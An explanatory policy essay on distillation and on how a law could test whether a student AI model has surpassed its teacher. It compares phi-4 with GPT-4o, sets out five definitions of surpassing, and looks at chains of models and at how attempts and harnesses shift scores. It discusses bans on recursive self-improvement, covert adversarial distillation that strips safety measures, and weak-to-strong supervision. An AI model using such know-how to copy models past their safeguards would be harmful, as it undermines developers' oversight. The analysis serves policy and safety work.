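# Defining when a student AI model has surpassed its teacher

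## Distillation, uneven abilities and why a rule would compare student with teacher

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on material supplied by another, called the teacher. Developers usually do this to cut costs. A large language model (a program trained on an enormous amount of existing text to write text piece by piece) needs expensive hardware to run, while a small model trained on its output can often do much of the same work on a laptop or a phone. Most students are therefore smaller than their teachers, and developers expect them to be somewhat worse. But a student can also be as large as its teacher or larger, and it can end up better.

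This complicates one kind of AI policy. Some campaigners want governments to forbid the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, because they fear a loop in which each generation builds a stronger one faster than people can follow. Distillation uses one AI system to make another. A legislature that wanted to prevent this loop without outlawing every cheap small model might allow distillation on condition that the student stays below its teacher. Someone would then have to define "below" for two models that are each better at different things.

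### What the teacher supplies

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The most direct form of distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

Take an invented case. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher puts 90% on Canberra, 8% on Sydney and 2% on everything else, while the student puts 50%, 45% and 5%. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

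KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T × ln(p_T / p_S)

Here p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a token, and the sum runs over all tokens. In this example the divergence is about 0.37. Training nudges the student's parameters (the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the divergence at a huge number of positions across a huge collection of texts. Ordinary text would show the student only that the next word was Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is the likely mistake. The divergence reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so perfect success would produce only a replica of the teacher.

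A second form needs only the teacher's written output. Engineers send the teacher prompts, keep the answers, and train the student to predict them like any other text. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew five answers from the teacher for each of 939,000 prompts and trained the student on those answers.

The teacher can also grade. A student that has trained only on finished answers from elsewhere is prone to go wrong once its own answer drifts away from anything it met in training. The main method in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, generalised knowledge distillation, deals with this by having the student write some of the answers and then measuring, at every token, how far its probabilities stood from the teacher's. Training minimises

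(1 − λ) × (average disagreement on answers from the dataset) + λ × (average disagreement on answers the student wrote)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the student's own writing.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a blunter kind of grading that Microsoft used to train phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The team collected answers to the same prompts from phi-4 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o then scored the answers for accuracy, style and detail, and the team used the scores to form about 850,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Further training made phi-4 more likely to produce the better answer in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one.

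In practice the forms blend. The pipeline behind *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a corpus of 191 billion tokens for training small models in science and mathematics, combines grading and written output in one step. When the student gets a question wrong, the teacher diagnoses the likely misconception and writes an explanation to correct it.

With plenty of data, the choice of form may matter very little. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student under a 70-billion-parameter teacher and averaged the scores on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The student scored 51.5 with token-by-token grading, 50.5 with written answers alone, and 51.6 when trained directly on the same dataset with no teacher. They think the teacher had little left to pass on because it and the student had learned from the same dataset. A stronger teacher with wider training added around 4 points.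 The original teacher averaged 66.4 and beat every version of the student on every benchmark, by just under 9 to just over 22 points, so no legal test is needed to tell which model is ahead.

The dispute over whether distillation was permitted is separate from the question of whether the student surpassed its teacher. In its *Issue Brief* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, done inside one company or under a licence that allows it, from adversarial distillation, in which someone gathers a model's outputs covertly and often in breach of its developer's terms. The Forum worries that the copier gets the model's abilities without its safety measures. Either kind of distillation can produce a student that is better or worse than its teacher. Under the Forum's definition, the student performs slightly worse, with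 "minimal performance loss", and the brief contains no test for a student that performs better.

The brief observes that people who copy a model choose which abilities to extract. Someone planning cyber attacks, for example, would copy its coding skill and ignore the rest. Honest developers also choose what to train a student on, and a student trained mostly on one kind of material will have uneven abilities.

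### How a student gets ahead

If imitation were the whole of it, the teacher would be something like a ceiling. Developers do other things as well.

Developers can help a student surpass its teacher by discarding the teacher's mistakes. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues generated several independent answers to each question in a large collection. They dropped questions where all the answers agreed as too easy, and questions where the answers varied widely as too hard or too vague. For the rest, they took the most common answer as correct. They also ran model-written code against tests. Voting gives the student better answers than the teacher typically produces on problems the teacher usually gets right. If the teacher is right in 60% of attempts, the majority of five independent attempts is right at least 68% of the time. Voting can make the answers worse on problems the teacher usually gets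 wrong. If the teacher is right in 40% of attempts and always makes the same error, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Checks against the outside world can do more, because they bring in information that the teacher never had. Abdin and colleagues built some of phi-4's training pairs using pivotal token search. A program samples many continuations from various points in a worked solution and compares their final answers with the known correct one. This identifies individual tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of success. Often the bad token is not itself an error but makes a later one more likely. Training then favours the good token over the bad one at that point. The signal comes from an answer key or a test suite, not from GPT-4o's judgments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, also draws its signal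 from outside the teacher when the reward is for a verifiably correct answer.

The student also learned from sources other than its teacher. Microsoft trained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens before any of the grading. Synthetic text made up 40% of those tokens, and web pages rewritten by models made up another 15%. Filtered web pages supplied 15%, acquired material such as books and academic papers 10%, and code, some of it synthetic, the remaining 20%. So at least a quarter of the text was not written or reworded by a model. Abdin and colleagues also found that the model learned substantially more from questions written by people than from synthetic ones.

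They present the outcome as evidence that their methods "go beyond distillation". That is right in the sense that a pure copy could not have done it. But a regulator should be wary of the phrase, because training on a teacher's outputs is still distillation when it is combined with other methods, as it nearly always is in a modern model.

### What "ahead" looked like for phi-4

Microsoft's report dates from December 2024, and both models are long out of date, so the scores are history. The pattern in them is what matters. Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4o as phi-4's teacher and put the two side by side on thirteen benchmarks:

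| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o (teacher) | phi-4 (student) | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 74.6 | 80.4 | +5.8 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 50.6 | 56.1 | +5.5 |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended chat requests | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 73.0 | 70.4 | −2.6 |
| MMLU | academic questions in many subjects | 88.1 | 84.8 | −3.3 |
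| HumanEval+ | short programs, stricter checks | 88.0 | 82.8 | −5.2 |
| DROP | reasoning over a passage | 80.9 | 75.5 | −5.4 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 90.6 | 82.6 | −8.0 |
| MGSM | school mathematics in several languages | 90.4 | 80.6 | −9.8 |
| LiveBench | mixed, regularly renewed questions | 57.6 | 47.6 | −10.0 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal test | 72.4 | 56.2 | −16.2 |
| IFEval | obeying explicit instructions | 84.8 | 63.0 | −21.8 |
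| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 39.4 | 3.0 | −36.4 |

The student wins two comparisons and loses eleven. The claim in the report's abstract that phi-4 substantially surpasses its teacher is still fair as worded, because it covers only question-answering in science and mathematics. Without that qualification, the claim would be false, or at least very strange, because phi-4 got 3% of short factual questions right.

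A list like this, which gives a score for each kind of task without combining the scores, is a capability profile. It shows differences that a single number hides. The student's two wins are moderate, while its losses range from very small on Arena-Hard to very large on SimpleQA. Within mathematics, the student leads by nearly 6 points on competition problems but trails by nearly 10 on school problems set in several languages. Anyone who asks whether phi-4 had overtaken GPT-4o at mathematics has to decide first which of those results counts, or how to combine them.

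Leaked test questions do not seem to explain phi-4's lead in mathematics. Abdin and colleagues also tested it on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting its training data, and it outscored much larger models on those too.

The training recipe partly explains the weakness at facts. When the same team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, it scored 12.1 points higher than phi-4's predecessor on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Exercises and worked solutions are good material for practising reasoning, but they leave out most of the miscellaneous facts found on the web. The unevenness follows from what distillation is good for, so it should also appear in other students that learn from similar material.

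### The ban that raises the question

The proposed bans are a response to the fear of recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as an AI system building a better AI system, which then builds an even better one. The word "better" makes this a comparison between each system and the one that built it. Without that word, the description would also cover a spam filter used to clean the training text for another model.

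Some student models later become teachers. For the training data behind *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA's engineers had phi-4, itself a student of GPT-4o, write mathematical dialogues using templates such as a debate or an interview. If every student in such a chain must stay less capable than its teacher, capability can only fall from one model to the next, but it can rise if students are allowed to surpass their teachers. This is the best argument for tying permission to a comparison between student and teacher.

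Comparing a student with its teacher is an imperfect test for recursive improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the defining feature of recursive improvement is that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next, and that a change to one component need not raise a system's general research ability. phi-4 outscored GPT-4o in competition mathematics, but this did not obviously make it a better AI researcher, especially since it scored lower on coding. A student that trails its teacher everywhere might still speed up research if it is cheap enough to run thousands of copies.

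*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, contains a detailed version of the ban. Its opening stage, Phase 0, aims to prevent superintelligence (AI more capable than humans across a general range of tasks) for twenty years. The first of the stage's four safety conditions, "No AIs improving AIs", bars AIs from a "major role" in research or development that improves AIs. Developers could still legally have a coding assistant fix typos or write a trivial function, but they could not use a language model to train itself by optimising its parameters. The other three conditions cover AIs that could break out of their environment, AIs with no bounds on what they may do, and the general intelligence of AI systems.

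Distillation falls somewhere between those examples. The teacher only supplies text, probabilities or grades, and an ordinary training program uses them to change the student's parameters. But synthetic text made up 40% of phi-4's main training, which few people would call a minor contribution.

Critics objected to the words "major role". One argued that the boundary would be either far too restrictive to put into practice or far too weak to be worth having. For example, a programmer might ask an assistant for a routine that searches for good training settings, then edit the result. The programmer could have written the routine alone, only more slowly, so it is unclear whether it counts as a trivial function, or how much time the assistant must save before its help becomes major. Laboratories would have a strong incentive to interpret the boundary in their own favor. The same critic doubted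 that the condition added much safety, since the plan's other conditions already cover most of the dangers, and thought that policymakers would take the whole plan less seriously because of it.

ControlAI's side replied that the condition is narrower than it looks because it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. This excludes most innocuous software. A rejoinder in the same exchange was that the measure is still onerous, because optimisation finds the parameters of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. That seems right, and the reply doesn't narrow the condition for distillation, where teacher and student are both found systems. The definition of "found systems" also doesn't clarify what counts as a "major role".

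In another online discussion of a red line on self-improvement, one participant pointed out that distillation, and even training, could count as self-improvement, and that laboratories already use AI for much of their coding and evaluation. If the line covered only fully autonomous research, a laboratory could comply by having a human approve every AI decision without scrutiny. The participant suggested drawing the line at a dangerous level of measured ability instead of restricting research methods.

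That suggestion needs good measurements, and so would a comparison of student with teacher. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says that no yardstick for intelligence exists. He says the amount of computing power used in training is the best stand-in available but an unreliable one, because better algorithms can raise performance without more computing power.

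The group's later policy list, in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, would prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors of superintelligence, "such as automated AI research and hacking". Neither the list nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief includes a test for whether a student has surpassed its teacher. A rule that allowed distillation only while the student stayed below the teacher's level would need its own test.

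An invented pair of models makes the difficulty easier to handle than thirteen real benchmarks do. Call the teacher T and the student S. In this invention T took 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and S took 2 × 10²⁴, with another 3 × 10²⁴ spent on generating S's training data. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Domain (invented scores) | Teacher T | Student S |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70 | 82 |
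| Coding | 64 | 68 |
| Science questions | 72 | 74 |
| Factual recall | 60 | 34 |
| Instruction-following | 85 | 76 |
| Offensive cyber | 30 | 38 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 45 | 40 |

S leads in four of the seven domains and trails in three. Its largest deficit, 26 points in factual recall, is more than twice its largest lead, 12 points in maths. Its second-largest lead is 8 points, in breaking into computers.

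## Five ways to define surpassing

For the hypothetical student S and teacher T, whether S has surpassed T depends on how a rule treats a mix of leads and deficits across domains. Let t_i and s_i be the teacher's and student's scores in domain i, and let d_i = s_i − t_i, so a positive d_i means the student leads.

| Domain (invented scores) | Teacher T | Student S | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70 | 82 | +12 |
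| Coding | 64 | 68 | +4 |
| Science questions | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| Factual recall | 60 | 34 | −26 |
| Instruction-following | 85 | 76 | −9 |
| Offensive cyber | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 45 | 40 | −5 |

A legislator could plausibly choose any of five definitions, which require a few more symbols. The margin m is the difference in score that a rule treats as too small to matter. There are n domains, and the weights w_i, which add up to 1, set how much each domain counts. L is a fixed level of a dangerous capability, and c is the domain used to measure it.

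| Test | The student has surpassed the teacher if | Result for the invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| All-domain | d_i ≥ 0 in every domain and d_i > 0 in at least one | No: S trails in three domains |
| Any-domain | d_i > m in at least one domain | Yes, for any margin below 12 points |
| Majority | d_i > 0 in more than n/2 domains | Yes: 4 of 7 |
| Average | Σ w_i × d_i > 0 | No, with equal weights: 58.9 against 60.9 |
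| Danger-threshold | s_c ≥ L and t_c < L | Yes, if the cyber level is 35 |

So S has surpassed T under three definitions and not under the other two, on the same fourteen numbers.

The danger-threshold test depends on the models' scores as well as the gap between them. S scores 38 on cyber and T scores 30, so S surpasses T only if the threshold L is above 30 and no higher than 38. If L is 40, neither model reaches it, and if L is 25, both do. In either case S has not surpassed T, although it still leads by 8 points.

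The real pair from Microsoft's report gives different results. phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two of thirteen benchmarks and trailed it by about 8 points on a plain average, so it fails the all-domain, majority and average tests. The any-domain result depends on the margin required. phi-4's largest lead was 5.8 points, so it passes with a margin of 5 and fails with a margin of 6. None of the thirteen benchmarks measured a dangerous capability, so the danger-threshold test can't be applied.

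If the margin is zero and the list includes the dangerous capabilities, a student that surpasses its teacher under any of the other tests also surpasses it under the any-domain test, which makes that test the strictest of the five for developers.

### What a legislator gives up

A "yes" under the all-domain test is hard to dispute, because nobody has to decide whether maths matters more than facts. Economists call this idea Pareto dominance. But a law based on this test would almost never apply, because a developer could easily avoid a "yes". If S improved to 100% in six domains but stayed one point behind T in factual recall, it would still count as below its teacher. The developer would not need to sabotage the student, since one trained like phi-4 will probably be weak at facts anyway.

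The any-domain test suits people who worry about specific abilities. If someone uses S to break into computers, its poor memory for facts won't hinder them much. The European Union already has something close to this test in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that signs the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and finds that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may then skip independent external testing. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and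 a small model together and relies on its safety work for the largest when it releases the others.

The code applies the comparison separately to each kind of risk. If T were the reference model, S would fail on cyber attacks, where it leads by 8 points, but could still pass on biology, where it trails by 5. Developers may also disregard small gains that add no material risk. Most importantly, a developer whose model fails only has to carry out the full safety assessment, which makes a strict test much easier to defend than if failing meant a ban on the model.

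A ban triggered by the any-domain test would apply to a student that beat its teacher only at translating Welsh, if Welsh translation were on the list. The test's result also depends heavily on how finely the domains are divided, as phi-4's split results in mathematics illustrate. With fine enough divisions, nearly every student will beat its teacher at something, sometimes by chance.

The majority test needs no weights, and one extreme result cannot decide it. But it ignores the size of the differences, so S's 2-point lead in science questions counts as much as its 26-point deficit in factual recall. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. If a regulator merged maths, coding and science questions into a single reasoning domain, S would lead in two of five domains instead of four of seven, and the answer would change from yes to no.

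The field averages scores by default. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) call this the "unspoken utilitarian principles" of benchmarks, since a loss in one place is acceptable if a gain elsewhere outweighs it. An average reflects the size of the differences, but the legislator has to accept a fixed rate at which one ability makes up for another. With equal weights, S's cyber score could rise from 38 to 51, 21 points above T's, and S would still average below T because its factual recall is so poor. The result also depends on the weights. Without factual recall, S would average 63.0 and T 61.0.

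The danger-threshold test lets a legislator ignore Welsh and trivia. Besides the difficulty of setting the level, the test has two large gaps. It doesn't limit abilities that nobody has listed as dangerous, so a student could become far better than its teacher at AI research unless AI research is on the list. It also stops working once the teacher has reached the level. If T scored 36 on cyber and L were 35, a student could score 95 and still comply.

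Existing texts often don't specify which of these tests to use. The EU's AI Act, as the code quotes it, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, but doesn't specify how many of them must match. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, calls for strong security around any model whose capabilities are "not inferior" to those of some model that anyone can download. S is inferior to T if the word means having a lower average, but not if it means being behind on everything. The template defines dangerous capabilities much more precisely. A model reaches its cyber threshold when, after testers have drawn out its abilities, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

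### Definitions from research

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "surpass" to mean scoring higher than the teacher on one test. In *Can Students Beyond the Teacher?*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) correct the teacher's wrong predictions before the student learns from them, and judge the result by prediction accuracy. They believe their method is the first that lets a student surpass its teacher. That claim is hard to accept because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) had already reported students that consistently outperformed their teachers.

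Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, give a condition under which a student gets ahead in this sense. They write R(f) for the risk of a model f, which is its expected error on a given kind of task. They then sort the possible inputs into two regions. In the student-favoured region (SFS) the student's error is no higher than the teacher's, and in the teacher-favoured region (TFS) it is higher. The difference in total risk splits the same way:

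R(student) − R(teacher) = [R_SFS(student) − R_SFS(teacher)] + [R_TFS(student) − R_TFS(teacher)]

The first bracket is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive. The student therefore has the lower total error exactly when its advantage on its own ground is larger than its deficit on the teacher's. So far this is only bookkeeping. The theorem replaces the deficit with an upper limit on it, and concludes that the student does at least as well overall if

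R_SFS(teacher) − R_SFS(student) ≥ O(|F_s| / n_TFS^α) + ε_TFS

The left side is the student's advantage. On the right, n_TFS is the number of training examples from the teacher-favoured region, |F_s| measures the complexity of the functions the student can represent, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the student learns from the teacher. O(…) means "at most some constant times this", so the first term shrinks as examples accumulate. More data doesn't reduce the second term, ε_TFS, which is the gap between the teacher and the best possible model of the student's type.

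Feng and colleagues write "if and only if" in their introduction, but their theorem proves only the "if" direction. The true deficit may be well below the limit, so a student can surpass its teacher without meeting the condition. A regulator also couldn't calculate the limit, because nobody knows the constant.

The theorem does suggest how to train a student that wins. On each example, Feng and colleagues weigh imitation of the teacher against learning from the correct answer. Their formula for the weight on imitation simplifies to

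L_S / (L_S + L_T)

where L_S and L_T are the errors that student and teacher make on the example after ordinary training. If the student's error is three times the teacher's, imitation gets a weight of 75%. Where the student is already better, it learns mostly from the correct answer and keeps its advantage.

They tried this, together with a schedule that uses half-trained versions of the teacher, on a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher across six medical tasks in English and Japanese. On one task, picking out medical terms in a text, the student scored 0.711 to the teacher's 0.667 on a measure that penalises both missed terms and false ones. The student's advantage added up to 33.3 over the examples where it did better, and its deficit on the others added up to 20.4. It also scored higher at disease classification, but the lead, 0.986 to 0.985, is too small to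 take seriously. The teacher did better on the other four tasks and had the higher average, 0.773 to 0.763. Feng and colleagues write that the student surpassed its teacher in multiple tasks, which is true as an any-domain claim, but the student did not surpass its teacher by majority or average.

The theorem uses a form of the average test. It assumes a fixed mix of tasks, from which the training examples also come, and weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. S leads T by a total of 26 points in some domains and trails by a total of 40 in others. If all seven domains are equally common, this net deficit of 14 points puts S's average 2 points below T's.

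A second definition covers students with several teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, say that a model f̂, which has learned from experts f_1 to f_k, achieves transcendence if

R_test(f̂) > max R_test(f_i)

R is now the average reward over a chosen distribution of test inputs, so higher is better. The student has to beat its best teacher. With a single teacher, the maximum is that teacher's reward, so the definition is the same as the average test.

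If surpassing means outscoring the best expert, a perfect imitator cannot do it. Its output probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. A low temperature can lift the student above them. This setting makes the software choose the most probable output almost every time instead of drawing at random. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer 64% of the time and each of nine wrong answers 4% of the time. A student that copies those probabilities exactly and always chooses the most likely answer is right every time. The teacher would be too at the same setting, so the student does better only because the teacher was run at a worse setting.

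Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on the games of human players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at a very low temperature both models played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay those players. The researchers suspect that these players' games were less varied, so a majority vote could correct less. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A law built on average reward would not distinguish gains from removing errors from gains from finding such solutions.

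Their proofs rest on strong assumptions about the tasks. Every expert faces the same mix of inputs, every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, and the test resembles the training. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, keep the definition and drop the assumptions one at a time. They call the case above skill denoising. In an experiment with made-up facts, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew as little as 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions. In skill selection, the experts no longer share one mix of inputs. Lawyers, for example, write more about law, so the student learns about law mostly from people who know it. In skill generalisation, the test questions never occur in training, and the student has to combine facts that no single expert held together. A regulator who tested only questions that occur in training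 would miss this last kind of gain.

Burns and colleagues started from students that were stronger than their teachers to begin with. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and let a weak model play the part of the people. They took three measurements for each task. Weak performance is the teacher's score. Weak-to-strong performance is the score of a strong student trained on the teacher's answers. The strong ceiling is what the same student model scores after training on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure, the performance gap recovered:

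PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. In these 2023 experiments, which used models that have long since been superseded, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also strengthened its confidence in its own predictions.

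Whenever the ceiling is above the teacher, a PGR above 0 means that the student has surpassed the teacher on that task, but the PGR is a poor measure of the size of the lead. If the teacher scores 60, the PGR is 0.5 both when the student scores 75 with a ceiling of 90 and when the student scores 61 with a ceiling of 62. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR falls steadily as the gap between teacher and ceiling widens, so a low value does not rule out a large lead. The measure also applies to only one task at a time and needs known correct answers. It makes no assumption about the mix of tasks, so it does not solve a legislator's main problem.

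*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in one mathematical setting, a strong student can beat its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Measuring that disagreement doesn't require correct answers. Applying the guarantee to a real language model would be risky, though, because it is hard to check that the proof's conditions hold there.

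### What happens over several generations

The best argument for comparing students with teachers was that it would stop capability from rising along a chain of models, but only some of the tests do that.

Three invented models have these scores in three domains: A (3, 2, 1), B (2, 1, 3) and C (1, 3, 2). A beats B in the first two domains, B beats C in the first and third, and C beats A in the second and third. If A teaches B and B teaches C, each student loses to its own teacher under the majority test, so the law permits both, even though C has surpassed A.

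Nothing much has improved in that example, because each model's scores add up to 6. But a chain can also climb:

| Model (invented scores) | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Against its own teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| Second | 49 | 49 | 60 | trails in two of three |
| Third | 48 | 59 | 59 | trails in two of three |
| Fourth | 58 | 58 | 58 | trails in two of three |

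Every student trails its teacher in most domains, yet the fourth model is 8 points better than the first in every domain. Three more steps of the same kind would add another 8 points. The majority test is therefore close to useless for limiting recursive improvement.

The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, using voters instead of domains. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found it in real benchmark results for older models. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 school and university subjects it examined. Speed and accuracy trade off against each other more than maths and coding do, so cycles among abilities alone are probably rarer. Distillation makes them more likely,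 because developers choose what a student will be good at.

Cycles cannot arise if the models can be placed along a line so that, on each measure, rankings peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this condition held for every subject in 1,426. A regulator could run the same check before relying on a majority, but would have to repeat it for each new student.

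A different rule for combining rankings would not remove the difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking and also meet three modest conditions: no single measure always determines the result, an option that is ahead on every measure comes out ahead, and the order of two options does not depend on a third. The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, because the average uses the size of each difference, but averaging treats a point in one domain as comparable with a point in another. The theorem does apply to an average of leaderboard positions. When Gordienko and colleagues added one weak model, Llama-2, to a list of fifteen, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Under a law based on such positions, S could surpass T because another company released a third model.

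If the weights and questions stay fixed, the average test holds along a chain of models in which each student teaches the next. If no student averages more than its teacher, the last student cannot average more than the first teacher, although its cyber score may be much higher. The any-domain test holds in every domain only if the margin is zero. With a margin of 5 points, each generation can gain 5 points in every domain, so ten generations can gain 50. The danger-threshold test also holds if the first teacher was below the threshold, because no permitted student can then cross it.

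The all-domain test does worst. A teacher that scores 50 in each of three domains can train a student that scores 49, 90 and 90, which can then train a student that scores 90, 89 and 90. Each student trails its own teacher in one domain, so both comply, but the second student beats the original teacher by at least 39 points in every domain. A legislator could close these routes by comparing each student with every model in its ancestry, provided that someone records the ancestry.

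## Fixing which teacher and which student are compared

Once someone records a model's ancestry, an assessor knows which models to compare. But a model's score also depends on how it is run, and the fourteen percentages for S and T came without those details. Before testing, the assessor has to fix the version of each model, whether its safeguards are on, which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets at each task and how long it can think. The assessor also has to decide how much effort testers should put into elicitation, which means bringing out the most each model can do through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or light training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models, and *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have drawn unsuspected abilities out of models long after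 their release.

### The number of attempts

Suppose a teacher solves 40% of a set of tasks in one attempt and its student solves 55%. Now let the teacher try each task four times, with a checker, such as a test suite for code, that recognises a correct answer. If every attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the teacher misses a task only when all four attempts fail, so the share it solves is

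1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

The student's 55% is 15 points above the teacher's score with one attempt and 32 points below the teacher's score with four. If the student also gets four attempts, it solves 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96%, and leads by 9 points. Under an any-domain test with a margin of 10, the student has therefore surpassed its teacher when each gets one attempt, but not when each gets four.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to get stuck on the same tasks. In the extreme case, the student solves the same 55% of tasks every time and never solves the rest. Extra attempts then don't raise its score, and at four attempts each the teacher leads by 87% to 55%. Because the result can depend on the number of attempts even when both models get the same number, the assessor has to choose that number, and the sensible choice depends on whether users would have a checker. For example,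 someone breaking into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, while someone asking for the date of a battle doesn't.

In the invented pair, S scores 38 on offensive cyber and T scores 30, so S has surpassed T under the danger-threshold test if the danger level is 35. If those are one-attempt scores, four independent attempts would raise them to 85 and 76. Both models would be above the level, so S would no longer count as having surpassed T, although it is just as dangerous. A legislator therefore has to set the level and the number of attempts together.

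If the law exists to stop each generation from improving on the last, the comparison should give teacher and student the same number of attempts and the same access to a checker. A developer might object that the teacher had four attempts and a checker when it produced the training data, so the student's real teacher was the system that solves 87%. That is a fair description of what happened, but the student can have four attempts and a checker when it becomes a teacher, and that system would solve 96%.

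The student and teacher could also be compared at equal cost. Suppose a weaker student solves 25% of the tasks in one attempt but costs a tenth as much to run as the teacher. It can make ten attempts for the price of one by the teacher, and if those attempts are independent, it solves 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the tasks. Comparing at equal cost is arguably closer to the worry about automated research, since laboratories are limited by their budgets, not by a number of attempts. But developers distil models to make them cheap, so nearly every useful student would surpass its teacher at equal cost, which makes equal attempts the more workable basis.

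### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The test is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people.

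A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's inputs, available actions and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

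| Thinking setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Difference (points) | Cost of the Standard run, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $50,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $41,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,000 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,000 |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart, three times S's largest lead over T. At the low setting the difference is about 80 points. Differences this large can easily reverse a ranking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A comparison that ignored the harness could therefore put Opus 5 ahead of Astra, even though Astra leads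 by more than 30 points under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the mismatch added 37 points to its lead.

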